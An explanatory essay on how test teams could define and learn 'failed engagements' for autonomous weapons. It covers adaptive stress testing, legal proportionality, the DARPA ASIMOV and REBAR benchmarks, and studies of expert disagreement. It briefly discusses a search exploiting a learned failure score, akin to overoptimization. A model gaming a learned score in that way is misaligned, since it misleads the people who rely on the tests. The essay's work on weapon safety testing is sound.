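# Learning what counts as a failed autonomous weapon engagement from expert judgments

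## Failed engagements and the automated search for them

An autonomous weapon can pick out a target and fire on it without an operator approving the shot. Engineers test its software partly in simulation, where they can run far more engagements than in live trials. They can also automate the testing with an optimisation program that varies the weather, traffic, sensor noise and enemy's moves until it finds a run in which the weapon fails. The engineers then study that run and repair the software.

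The program needs a failure specification for this, meaning any computable rule or model that determines whether a run is a failure. One line of code is enough to detect a collision, but nobody has such a line for an unlawful or reckless attack, which people recognise by judging the case. One proposal is to collect such judgments from experts and use machine learning to fit the failure specification to them.

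### The drone above the ferry

In an invented case, a navy has put an air-defence battery on the shore beside a harbour to protect its base there against armed drones. The battery has a radar, a camera and small interceptor missiles. Drones may arrive too fast, and too many at once, for an operator to approve each shot, so the base commander has authorised the software to fire on its own. An operator watches and can stop the firing.

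A hostile drone comes in from the sea and crosses the route of a ferry with 300 people on board. The software identifies the drone correctly, fires, and destroys it 150 metres above the open deck. Burning wreckage falls towards the passengers. If the software had waited eight seconds, the drone would have been over empty water and still well short of the base.

A panel of officers and lawyers watching the recording may call this engagement a failure, even though it went well on the measures an engineer would normally log. The target was hostile, the interceptor hit it and nothing else, and the base is unharmed. The panel members may also disagree with each other, for instance if low sun had dazzled the camera and the ferry was running well off its timetable.

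### Why the case calls for judgment

The panel would start from the law of armed conflict. Many of its rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified, though it accepts the basic principles as binding. Under this law, an "attack" includes defensive violence, so a battery that only shoots at incoming drones is still attacking when it fires.

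Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or their property. The battery met this duty because an armed enemy drone is a military objective. Distinction would be the issue if the software had mistaken a television crew's drone for a hostile one.

Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The law gives no formula for weighing one against the other. In the harbour, the advantage depends on what the drone carried and where it was heading, and the harm depends on how the wreckage falls and how many people are underneath. Two careful lawyers could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the harm would be excessive.

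The precautions an attacker must take beforehand are to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose the means and method that limit civilian harm, and to call off an attack that turns out to be disproportionate. The eight seconds matter here because, even if stopping the drone was worth some risk to the passengers, a later shot might have given the same protection at much less risk. So an engagement can be proportionate and still be wrong. Whether waiting was feasible is again open to argument, because a second drone might have been close behind.

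All of this depends on what the attacker could have known at the time. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, making sensible use of the available information. Lawyers usually call this the "reasonable commander" standard. It makes failure hard to compute from outcomes, because a shot may be unlawful even if every fragment happens to miss the passengers, or lawful even if it kills people on the deck.

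A reviewer therefore has to see what the battery's sensors reported at each moment as well as what really happened. The trace, which is the time-ordered record of one simulated engagement, should include both. Autonomous weapons also make it harder to decide whose knowledge counts. The commander who switched the battery on in the morning had the ferry timetable, while the software had the radar picture at the moment of firing. The law applies to people and was not written for cases where knowledge is divided between a person and software.

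### The American definitions

US policy on these weapons is set out in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". No definition is universally accepted, but *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes this one as the most commonly cited. The definition covers weapons that an operator can override, so it includes the harbour battery.

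The battery would, however, be exempt from the directive's most demanding requirement. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, but operator-supervised systems do not if they defend a staffed installation against sudden or massed attacks and select only materiel as targets. They must still undergo realistic testing, including analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. When the software changes after initial operational testing, the directive calls for automated tools such as simulation "whenever feasible".

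The same directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The definition also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. If the ferry case is an unintended engagement, it is because of the collateral damage, since the commander wanted the drone shot down.

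The directive has a separate, narrower entry for "failure", which it defines as a loss of intended functionality or an inability to perform as intended or designed. This definition is too narrow for testing, because the battery may have done exactly what its designers programmed it to do. The useful standard is the panel verdict, the judgment that a chosen group of experts would reach on a trace after proper review, whether or not any component malfunctioned. One qualification in the directive also applies to this wider sense of failure. Minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, so a weapon that never fires does not qualify. Nor does a battery that holds its fire near every boat in the harbour, because it would lose the base.

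None of these texts contains a number. The directive uses the terms "acceptable" and "unacceptable" levels, and its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that this phrase has no formal or agreed definition. In 2016, the US mission to the United Nations explained that the vagueness was deliberate, since the right level changes with the environment. The directive leaves it to officials to formulate "concrete, testable requirements", both for the parts of a weapon that use no AI and for carrying out the department's ethical principles on AI.

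The wording above dates from January 2023, and a later edition may differ. In June 2026 the President ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The order went to the "Secretary of War", a title that reflects the secondary name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In late July Just Security still described the update as pending.

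### Falsification and robustness

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) compares several ways to search for failures once a failure specification, good or bad, has been supplied. Formal verification works on a mathematical model of the system and can prove that a failure never occurs in that model. It copes poorly with large systems, so people tend to apply it to simplified ones. Random simulation can run the real software, but failures of a mature system are rare, so finding one may take an enormous number of runs.

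Falsification uses optimisation to search for simulated conditions under which the system under test, here the battery's software, fails. It scales much better than proof, but a failure may still exist when the search finds none.

An optimiser needs to know whether it is getting warmer. A common way to tell it is robustness, a number that says how far a trace is from violating the specification, and that turns negative once the trace violates it. The simplest case uses miss distance. Let the rule be that no interceptor may come within 20 metres of a civilian vessel. Then

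robustness = the smallest value, over the whole trace, of (distance from interceptor to vessel − 20 metres).

A trace in which the interceptor passes 60 metres from a boat has a robustness of 40, while one in which it passes at 5 metres has a robustness of −15 and counts as a failure. The search changes the wind, the boat's course or the drone's approach, reruns the simulation, and keeps the changes that lower the robustness. Off-the-shelf optimisers can do this. Lee and colleagues mention an existing tool, S-TaLiRo, whose methods include simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck.

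Under this rule the ferry engagement passes by a wide margin, with a robustness of 130, because the interceptor never came closer than 150 metres to the ferry. Worse, a search that lowers the robustness will steer interceptors towards hulls. It may well find real failures there, but the rule doesn't guide it towards cases where a clean hit drops wreckage on a deck.

### Adaptive stress testing

Another weakness of plain falsification is that the worst case it finds is often far-fetched. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid it, and an engineer learns little from it. Their method, adaptive stress testing, searches for the most likely failures instead of the most extreme. They developed it on aircraft. As part of the validation team for ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration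 was then developing, they searched prototypes for the most likely ways to reach a near mid-air collision and reported the results to the developers.

The method has four parts.

- The simulator contains the system under test and its surroundings, and moves forward in steps. At each step the surroundings change partly through a disturbance *x*, which may be a gust, a sensor error or another vehicle's manoeuvre. A probability model gives *p*(*x* | *s*), the likelihood of that disturbance when the simulation is in state *s*.
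- The system under test receives its observations and acts on them. The method treats it as a black box.
- The failure set *E* contains the states that count as failures.
- The solver chooses the disturbances. It is a reinforcement learning or tree search algorithm, meaning that it tries sequences of choices, collects a reward for each and shifts its effort towards the sequences that paid best.

The goal is the sequence of disturbances with the highest total probability among all those that end in *E*. The solver pursues it through a reward with three cases:

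| When | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| The run ends in *E* | *R*, a constant of zero or more (zero in what follows) |
| The run ends outside *E* | −*d*, where *d* measures how far the run was from failure |
| Any earlier step | log *p*(*x* \| *s*) |

The last row gives less likely disturbances a larger penalty. The natural logarithm of 1 is 0, that of 0.1 is about −2.3, and that of 0.001 is about −6.9. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that reach *E*, the one with the highest total reward is also the most probable.

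Three harbour runs with invented numbers illustrate the scoring. In the highest-scoring run, the ferry leaves early and the drone happens to follow the shipping lane, a combination with probability 0.001. The run ends in *E* and scores −6.9. A second run also ends in *E*, but it needs a dead transponder on the ferry and a dazzled camera, a combination with probability 0.0002, so it scores −8.5. In the third, the traffic is ordinary, with probability 0.5, and the drone comes down over open water. That run ends outside *E* with *d* = 100, so it scores −100.7.

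The ranking depends on the scale of *d*. If the third run had ended with *d* = 2, it would have scored −2.7 and ranked above both failures. Lee and colleagues therefore require the gap between *R* and −*d* to be large enough that reaching *E* takes priority over likelihood. If no sensible distance is available, a large constant penalty can replace *d*, but the score then no longer rewards runs for getting closer to *E*, and the search may take far longer.

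The team received the collision-avoidance software as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so they let the solver choose only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same list of seeds always produces the same run, so the solver can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds up to that point. If the method were used for weapons, a contractor would not have to disclose its code, and a panel could watch the exact engagement that the search found. A differential version of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for failures of one that the other avoids. This version would be suitable for checking whether a software update has made a weapon worse.

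The probability model transfers to weapons less easily, because testers can measure how often gusts and ferry delays occur but not how often an enemy will use a given tactic. An enemy who learns that the battery fires carelessly over ferries will send drones over ferries. A model fitted to past attacks would give that approach a low probability and steer the search away from it, although Directive 3000.09 specifically calls for testing against adaptive adversaries. Testers can fix the enemy's behaviour by assumption or apply no penalty for improbable enemy behaviour, but they have to make that choice deliberately.

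### Everything depends on *E*

In the black-box version, the simulator returns three things to the solver at each step: the likelihood of the step, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance. The failure specification determines the last two. Lee and colleagues note that the event "can be arbitrarily defined", and for aircraft they could use aviation's standard definition of a near mid-air collision. The ferry has no standard definition of failure, so someone must supply *E*, and the solver will search just as thoroughly with a bad *E* as with a good one.

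*E* as written is also a set of states, and a single state at the moment of interception does not show whether the battery could have waited, or whether the ferry had been on its radar for a minute beforehand. In principle, this is simple to fix. The simulator includes the record of the run in its state, which in effect makes *E* a set of traces. The remaining problem is to specify which traces belong in *E*.

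The first question is whether *E* can be learned from judgments. Experts would review simulated engagements and give each a label, which is one person's recorded judgment of the trace. A program would then generalise from the labels to traces that nobody has reviewed. Its task is to predict the panel verdict, which is harder when the experts disagree with one another.

The second question is how mistakes in the learned *E* affect the search. Suppose *E* wrongly includes every interception near an empty, moored ferry. Each of these is a false alarm, a trace that counts as a failure under the specification but not in the panel's judgment. Moored ferries are common, so such runs are probable, and a search for the most probable member of *E* will return them ahead of any real failure. Suppose instead that *E* leaves out wreckage falling on small open boats. Each of those runs is a missed failure,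 one the panel would identify but the specification does not include. The solver receives a penalty for such a run, so the search moves elsewhere. Developers of language models know a similar problem as overoptimization, in which a learned score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. How far anyone can trust the results of a search for failed engagements depends on whether the search exploits a learned *E* in the same way, and how badly.

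## Deciding which failures to write down and which to learn

A test team can supply *E* by writing rules that a program checks against each trace, or by having experts label traces and fitting a model to the labels. It has to choose separately for each kind of failure, and public debate gives it little help. *Women, Peace and Security Frameworks Must Apply to Defense AI* (Whelan and Frant, 2026) points out that a recent Brennan Center report calls for more testing of military AI without defining what to test, and that the report's examples of testing failures are all technical.

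Written rules are the natural place to start because they take little computing power, anyone can read them, and they give the same result every time. They can also be much subtler than a check for collisions. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) uses rules written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how measurements change over time. One example requires a self-driving car to classify another vehicle correctly within one second of it becoming visible to the car's laser sensor. A navy could write much the same rule for classifying a ferry detected by radar. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* went further and claimed that existing technology can ensure ethical behaviour on a mission, with no AI in the high-level mission definition or control.

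### Collisions the car did not cause

Written rules go wrong when an event that is easy to compute stands in for the failure that people care about. For example, in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) simulated cars approaching a pedestrian crossing and let a search algorithm control the pedestrians and the sensor noise. In a version with two cars and two pedestrians, they counted a failure whenever the lead car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. The search returned 25 failures, the most they had asked for. A pedestrian caused every one, typically by walking up to a car that had already stopped, so an engineer couldn't fix the problem by changing the car.

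To separate the car's faults from everyone else's, Corso and colleagues added a second set of written rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and two co-authors had published in 2017. RSS first computes a minimum safe distance from the speeds, the reaction time and the limits on acceleration and braking. In the simplest case, where a car with no reaction delay approaches a person standing still,

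safe distance = *v*² / 2*b*,

where *v* is the car's speed and *b* is how hard it must be able to brake. With the braking value from the experiment, a car at 11.1 metres per second (40 km/h) needs about nine metres. Once the gap is too small both lengthwise and sideways, each party owes a "proper response", such as braking at least as hard as a set minimum. A party that doesn't give one is responsible for the accident.

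The new *E* contained only those collisions in which the car had behaved improperly for more than a chosen fraction of the run. Corso and colleagues tried it with one car and one pedestrian. Under the old rule, the car was blameless in most of the collisions that the search found. Under the new one, the car had behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them for over a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor noise caused the car to drive on as a pedestrian walked out in front of it, which is a fault an engineer can work on. (The printed reward formula penalises runs more heavily the worse the car behaves, which would push the search the wrong way. Given the results, the sign is presumably a misprint.)

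Nobody has repeated this experiment with weapons, but the same problem should arise. If *E* contained every civilian death, a search of the harbour would return drones that hit the ferry before the battery could have fired, and speedboats that swerve under an interceptor at the last second.

The remedy is harder to apply to weapons, because there is no formula for excessive harm as there is for stopping distance. Under RSS, the car's behaviour also counts only once a collision is imminent, so a car that sped towards the crossing is blameless as long as it brakes properly from then on. In the ferry case, the battery may have made its mistake well before the moment of danger, if it had tracked the ferry for a minute and made no allowance for it. A fault rule like RSS exempts runs by removing them from *E*, so any mistake in the rule hides real failures from the search.

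### REBAR and the ASIMOV programme

The most thorough attempt to write everything down is a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In its solicitation, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), DARPA asked for ways to measure how ethically difficult a situation is for an autonomous weapon and how ready a given weapon is to handle it. The programme has two phases over 24 months and does not build weapons. In December 2024, DARPA announced contracts with seven organisations: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don’t know if what we’re trying to do is even possible".

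Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told The New Republic that ethics "isn't quantitative". Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, replied in effect that it would be useful to find out for certain whether that is true.

The solicitation's targets don't determine which failures to write down and which to learn. By the end of the second phase, a benchmark should be able to measure 95% of the cases it is given and return the same score 95% of the time when a case changes only slightly. Neither target measures agreement with lawyers or officers, although a separate advisory group reviews the results from a human point of view.

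The REBAR benchmark grew out of Kitware's contract, worth $3.9 million according to Kitware (2024). It appears to be the only ASIMOV benchmark with published test results from 2026. In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) start from the Pentagon's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable). They break these into 43 key attributes, such as classifying bystanders, then into 121 behaviours, and finally into 135 observables that a program can read from the simulation's logs. The weapon passes or fails each observable against a threshold. To pass at spotting vehicles, for instance, a drone must detect a vehicle in half of the camera frames where the vehicle is in view.

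Every observable also has an "ethical difficulty" from 0 to 100, which the team reads off a table of key factors. For spotting vehicles, the factors are rain, fog, altitude and the number of hours from solar noon. The lowest factor rating becomes the difficulty of the scene. In one of the team's examples, light rain rates only 20, so the whole scene rates 20 even though the other factors rate higher. This rule is meant to keep a success from earning more credit than the easiest aspect of the test justifies. It is cautious, but it can understate how hard a scene is. By the same table, the heaviest rain and fog with the drone 6,000 metres up would rate just 10 at solar noon.

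### A better score for a worse run

Diller and colleagues illustrate the scoring with three abstract observables, which can be given labels from the harbour example. A is detecting the ferry (difficulty 30), and B is tracking the drone through glare (80). Together they form one behaviour, keeping track of what is around the target. C is holding fire while people are underneath (50), and it forms a second behaviour by itself. Both behaviours belong to one key attribute.

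Each observable the battery achieves gets a score equal to its difficulty, and those it fails are left out of the calculation. Each higher level takes the lowest remaining score. A separate confidence figure gives the share of observables achieved.

| What the battery does | Behaviour 1 (A and B) | Behaviour 2 (C) | Key attribute | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Achieves all three | 30 | 50 | 30 | 100% |
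| Fails to detect the ferry | 80 | 50 | 50 | 67% |
| Fails to detect the ferry and fires over it | 80 | none | 80 | 33% |

The top two rows are the published example, with an average score of 40 and average confidence of 83%. The bottom row applies the same rule to a worse run. A battery scores higher if it misses the ferry than if it performs flawlessly, and highest if it also fires over the passengers.

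Diller and colleagues chose this method because it tracks successes and failures separately, and a person who reads both columns will notice that something went wrong. But a search program needs a single number to optimize. If a team set it to minimize the score, it would move away from runs in which the weapon fails at easy tasks.

The confidence figure isn't fully reliable either. The paper's formula counts how many of the items directly below have a score. Applied literally to the second row, it gives the key attribute 100%, because both behaviours still have a score. The worked example is based on observables instead, which gives 67%. For falsification, it would be better to ignore both summaries and use the pass-or-fail results at the bottom.

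Diller and colleagues tested a simulated quadrotor that searches an area for military targets, such as a mobile radar, and reports them. They ran 215 configurations that varied the direction of approach, the concealment, and the number and closeness of civilians. The drone did well at detecting objects, telling civilians from enemies, and completing its mission. It did badly at holding back from marking targets near civilian bystanders, even in easy scenes, which an overall mission score would not have shown. They concluded that nobody should deploy the drone where civilians are likely to be.

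Hand-written observables can therefore expose a serious weakness, at least in a drone that marks targets and doesn't fire. But Diller and colleagues describe building and updating the breakdown as highly labour-intensive, and the work requires people who know both robotics and the military task. A threshold for "near a bystander" also treats every case beyond it alike, whether the target was a parked radar or a missile about to hit the base.

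### Weighing one value against another

Taking the minimum avoids having to say how much military advantage outweighs a given amount of harm. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), researchers at the University of New South Wales, try to do this weighing in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*. They assume that someone has already found a good measure for each ethical attribute, although finding those measures is most of the problem in the ferry case. They then ask how much each measure should count when a simulation produces too many decisions for people to judge one by one.

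One example scores an autonomous weapon in two scenarios on force protection and proportionality. Scenario 1 averages 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, while Scenario 2 averages 8 and 10. A weighted sum ranks the scenarios, and a higher total means that using the weapon there is more favourable. One method sets the weights only from how the attributes vary across simulated situations. It gives force protection 0.54 and proportionality 0.46, so Scenario 1 ranks higher, with 9.94 against 8.92. Another method adds an expert's prior, a set of figures stated before the simulation runs. This raises the weight on proportionality to 0.93, so Scenario 2 ranks higher, with 9.86 against 4.77.

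Akay and colleagues take the reversal as evidence that human judgment matters. It does, but the formula uses that judgment oddly, giving an attribute more weight the further the simulation departs from the expert's figures. For proportionality, the expert had put 0.1 on Scenario 1 and 0.9 on Scenario 2, and the simulation gave 0.2 and 0.8. If the expert's figures had matched the simulation's, proportionality would have had no weight. The weight therefore reflects how surprised the expert would be by the simulation, which is a poor guide to how much civilian harm should count.

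Both projects also show that written rules still depend on judgment. Someone on the REBAR team had to decide that light rain is worth 20 points. A test team needs to work out whether people express their judgment better by setting such numbers in advance or by reacting to particular engagements.

### For and against learning

The case for learning is that people can often recognise a bad example without being able to state a rule. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) argues that experts know good fast-jet handling when they see it but can't say why. Giving reasons is a lawyer's job, but a lawyer who can explain why a particular shot over a ferry was excessive still can't supply a formula for judging the next one. Nor can anyone write a rule against a violation that nobody foresaw. *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (2026), which deals with defences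 against drones, argues that unintentional breaches of the law come to light only when people from several disciplines analyse a scenario together. This supports showing traces to a mixed panel, however the team then builds *E*.

Nobody appears to have published a failure specification for weapon engagements learned from labels, as of early December 2026. The nearest work stops short in various ways:

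- *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) fits a score to preferences between pairs of simulated flights, but a program with a known formula supplied the preferences in place of pilots.
- Software under trial at West Point gives an ethical score to commanders' choices about how to use autonomous weapons, according to DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). Its purpose is to train the commanders.
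- *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a multiple-choice test of how well language models follow military rules, suggests training small models just to flag violations of doctrine in a larger system's plans. That is only a suggestion.
- *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) proposes moving automated searches from driving to military drones, with jamming or spoofing as the objective. An unlawful attack by a drone that works perfectly would not register.

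The most serious objection to learning is that it could make it harder to hold people accountable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recounts that states party to the UN convention on conventional weapons have affirmed that humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that the opacity of autonomous weapons makes it hard to hold operators or developers to account. With a learned test, one opaque program would be checking another. Written documents at least have signatories. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt 2023) proposes that staff prepare written control directives in a simulated battlespace and that commanders approve them before an operation. An investigator could later ask the commander about each line.

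A learned model's scores may also be hard to explain. If a model gives the ferry engagement a failure score of 0.83, the contractor will want to know why, and a legal review can't use the answer that the engagement resembles others people disliked.

Both objections have partial answers. A learned model need not be opaque. *Reward Learning with Trees* fits a tree of yes-or-no questions that a person can read, and *World2Rules* (2026) learns logical rules about aircraft conflicts on the ground from records of violations and normal operations. Readable rules can still be wrong, but an expert can see the errors. Labels can also have signatories if the team records who judged each trace and why.

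The better reply to the objections is that the model can guide the search for failures without deciding which engagements failed. The panel then still watches the engagements that the search finds, and its members are responsible for calling them failures. The objections still apply in full if the model's own output decides what failed. Even when the model is only a guide, the panel never sees the failures that the model steered the search away from.

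### A rule for the harbour

The sensible course is to write down the clear prohibitions, learn only what is a matter of degree, and never let a learned score overrule a written prohibition. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests language models in simulated conflicts, starts from a similar distinction between clear red lines and complex grey zones.

To decide which side a rule belongs on, the team can ask whether the panel would call every trace that breaks it a failure. For the harbour battery, these would probably pass:

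- It fires after the operator has ordered it to stop.
- It fires at something that it has itself identified as civilian.
- It fires outside the area that the commander authorised.

The rule that no interceptor may come within 20 metres of a civilian vessel should not be a written prohibition. An interceptor might fly 15 metres from an empty, moored barge on its way to save the base, and few panels would object. Distance can still be an input to a learned model. An overbroad prohibition is especially harmful under this scheme because no learned score can override its false alarms, so the list of prohibitions should stay short.

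The model then has to learn whether the danger to the passengers was excessive and whether the battery could reasonably have waited eight seconds. The simulator can compute the facts that bear on these questions. What the experts supply is the judgment on those facts. The team could fit it with a classifier trained on labelled states or with a temporal-logic rule inferred from labelled traces. In either case,

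a trace is in *E* if it breaks a written prohibition **or** its learned score is at or above a chosen threshold.

Because of the "or", the model can add failures to *E* but can never remove one that a written rule has caught. A battery that ignores a stop order has failed, even if the model gives the run a score of 0.02 because the wreckage fell on open water. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues use a similar ordering in Lockheed Martin's part of ASIMOV. On their scale, 0 means the proposed use is illegal and 1 means minimal legal compliance as a military lawyer defines it. Ethical merits beyond the law go into a separate letter, so they can't make up for illegal use.

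The search should treat the two parts of *E* separately. Robustness for a written rule may be in metres or seconds, while the learned score runs from 0 to 1, so a solver that follows the smaller number would be comparing unrelated units. Running two searches avoids this and shows engineers which part a failure came from. It also confines any exploitation of the learned score to traces that break no written rule. These include the ferry engagement and most of the cases that led people to propose learning.

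The boundary between failures that are written down and failures that are learned can move as the panel labels more engagements. If the panel repeatedly and unanimously labels the same pattern a failure, the team can write it down as a prohibition, provided that the lawyers can word it so that it doesn't also cover the empty barge case.

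## Collecting expert judgments of simulated engagements

The learned part of *E* needs labels. Before labelling starts, the test team has to decide who the labellers are, what the replay shows them, what question they answer and which traces they label. Each of these choices can change the labels. Most of the evidence comes from written scenarios about attacks that people ordered, so applying it to replays of an autonomous weapon takes some guesswork.

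### Who judges

The obvious experts to ask are officers, who know what a crew can do in eight seconds, and lawyers, who know the rules. *Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) used two wartime scenarios to test how well such people agree about proportionality. The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. About 70% of the academics described themselves as qualified to join an official inquiry, so a test team might well hire people like them.

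*The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), an earlier report on the same experiment, gives the set-up and the numbers. In the scenario, one country has invaded another without justification. The defenders can bomb the invader's general headquarters, which would have considerable strategic value, or a fairly small air base, which would have tactical value. Both are beside a densely populated area, and an attack that did less harm would not achieve the same thing. Participants who accepted the target as legitimate then chose one of four answers: attack only if no civilian is at risk, attack at almost any cost in civilian lives, attack only if civilian deaths stay below a number the participant fills in, or "I can't give a reasoned answer".

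Statman and colleagues had no way to check whether an answer was correct, so they tested reliability in three ways.

**Convergence** means that experts give similar answers to the same case. The table shows the most civilian deaths that people would accept, and it covers only people who named a number. The brackets show the range of the middle half of the answers.

| | Headquarters | Air base |
| --- | --- | --- |
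| Academics | 125 (50–500) | 50 (15–100) |
| Officers | 50 (30–200) | 50 (20–100) |
| US citizens | 47.5 (10–100) | 40 (12–100) |

A quarter of these academics would accept no more than 50 deaths for the headquarters, and another quarter would accept 500 or more. The study's working standard was that the interquartile range should be no larger than the median. No group of experts met it, even after the researchers separated Americans from non-Americans. The lowest ratio of interquartile range to median was 1.15, for non-American academics judging the headquarters, and the highest was 5.43, for American officers judging the same target. The academics' figures come only from those who named a number, which 66 of the 289 did for the headquarters and 69 did for the air base.

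**Sensitivity** means accepting more deaths for a more valuable target. On average, academics and officers accepted significantly more deaths, in the statistical sense, for the more valuable target, and citizens did not. The difference is easy to see among the academics, but the officers' median answer was 50 for both targets, so their result depends on how the answers were spread around the median. Both expert groups also chose the two extreme answers less often than the citizens did.

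**Resistance to bias** means that irrelevant details do not change the answers. The researchers varied the order of the scenarios, whether the attack was in the past or the future, and whether the text mentioned 30 expected deaths. They concluded that these details influenced academics and citizens but not officers. The evidence for this is weak, because only two of the nine effects in the appendix (three details for each of three groups) were significant even at the 10% level, and chance alone would produce about one.

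The experts therefore understood the principle but disagreed on where to apply it. Combat experience made no real difference to the officers' answers, nor did academic field to the academics', but nationality did matter. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers, which the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* calls the most interesting finding.

In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016) asked 331 lawyers and legal academics about targeted killings of suspected terrorists. The experts' judgments followed the relevant facts but also correlated with their ideology. The study found no sign that ideology distorted how they processed the facts. This fits the later experiment, in which experts respond to the same factors but set different thresholds.

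The choice of panel therefore partly determines the answer. A navy will probably use its own officers and legal advisers, which is reasonable as long as everyone understands that the resulting *E* is that navy's standard and that an ally can't simply adopt it. There is also a case for including civilians, since they bear the risk. Including them would change the labels a good deal, because 26% of the citizens rejected the headquarters as a legitimate target, compared with 3% of the officers.

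### Replies to the study

Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor who replied to the study in the 2019 report, attributed the disagreement to a vague rule, conflicting moral intuitions and different guesses about the military advantage. A simulation can reduce the guessing, because the panel can see where the drone was heading and what was in its path. A writer on Just Security who had produced another set of bare scenarios defended leaving out the context as a choice of method, and denied assuming that most real judgments are made that way. Experts may well agree more about a detailed replay than about a paragraph of text, but that needs testing.

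Kremnitzer also suggested holding mock trials and asking people what losses among their own civilians they would accept if the enemy stood to gain a similar advantage. In the harbour case, the ferry passengers may already be the navy's own citizens, so a team could do the reverse by showing some officers the same trace with a foreign ferry and seeing whether the labels change.

Amichai Cohen, another law professor, thinks the number is the wrong thing to look for. He thinks proportionality protects civilians mainly by requiring commanders to gather intelligence, plan to reduce harm, give warning where possible, leave the decision to whoever knows most about the danger to civilians, and investigate afterwards. He notes that in the few cases where international criminal courts convicted someone over proportionality, the attackers had not taken every precaution, and that no court has convicted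 anyone for excessive harm alone.

This proposal suits labelling well because the team can ask whether the battery checked what was under the drone, whether a later shot was available, and whether the battery took it, rather than whether the harm was excessive. But if a battery has checked everything and has no later shot, someone still has to weigh the harm against the benefit of firing and judge whether it may fire over 300 people.

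Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan replied that experts do agree when the harm is tiny or enormous compared with the advantage, but that most attacks fall in between. They suggested holding back in doubtful cases, at least in wars that don't threaten a country's existence. *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), a philosophical follow-up, questions whether the experts can give practical guidance at all. It proposes assessing proportionality with virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses. That may help train commanders, but it is unclear how a panel could use it to judge a battery's software.

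Van Aaken and Sarel (2022) report a more encouraging result in *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis*. They gave differently worded versions of legal cases to administrative judges, law students and other students. The wording barely affected the judges' proportionality analysis, although other psychological effects influenced their decisions outside it. This is a reason to include people with judicial experience on the panel. It doesn't answer Statman and colleagues, though, because each judge could consistently apply a different threshold.

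### What the replay shows

People who know how an attack turned out find it hard to judge the attack only by what the attacker could have known. In *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, Broude and Levy (2019) measured this by giving people the same facts with different outcomes. One of their three scenarios drew on a 2009 air strike near Kunduz in Afghanistan, which killed up to 142 people around two stolen fuel trucks. A German prosecutor cleared the officers who had called in the strike, on the grounds that they did not know civilians were there.

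*How do you judge tough military decisions?* (Furze, 2019) reports that participants in all four groups tended to call the attack lawful if they had read that no civilians died and unlawful if they had read that some did. Israeli students with combat experience showed the least bias, and Australian officers also did comparatively well. Field experience therefore seems to reduce hindsight bias, although it did not improve agreement in the study by Statman and colleagues.

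Amateurs are not the only people who judge attacks by their results. *The conduct of hostilities, attack effects, and criminal accountability* (2024) observes that the relevant war crimes are almost always defined by conduct, yet critics often treat an attack's results as proof that it was illegal. According to the paper, results are evidence but rarely settle whether an attack was illegal.

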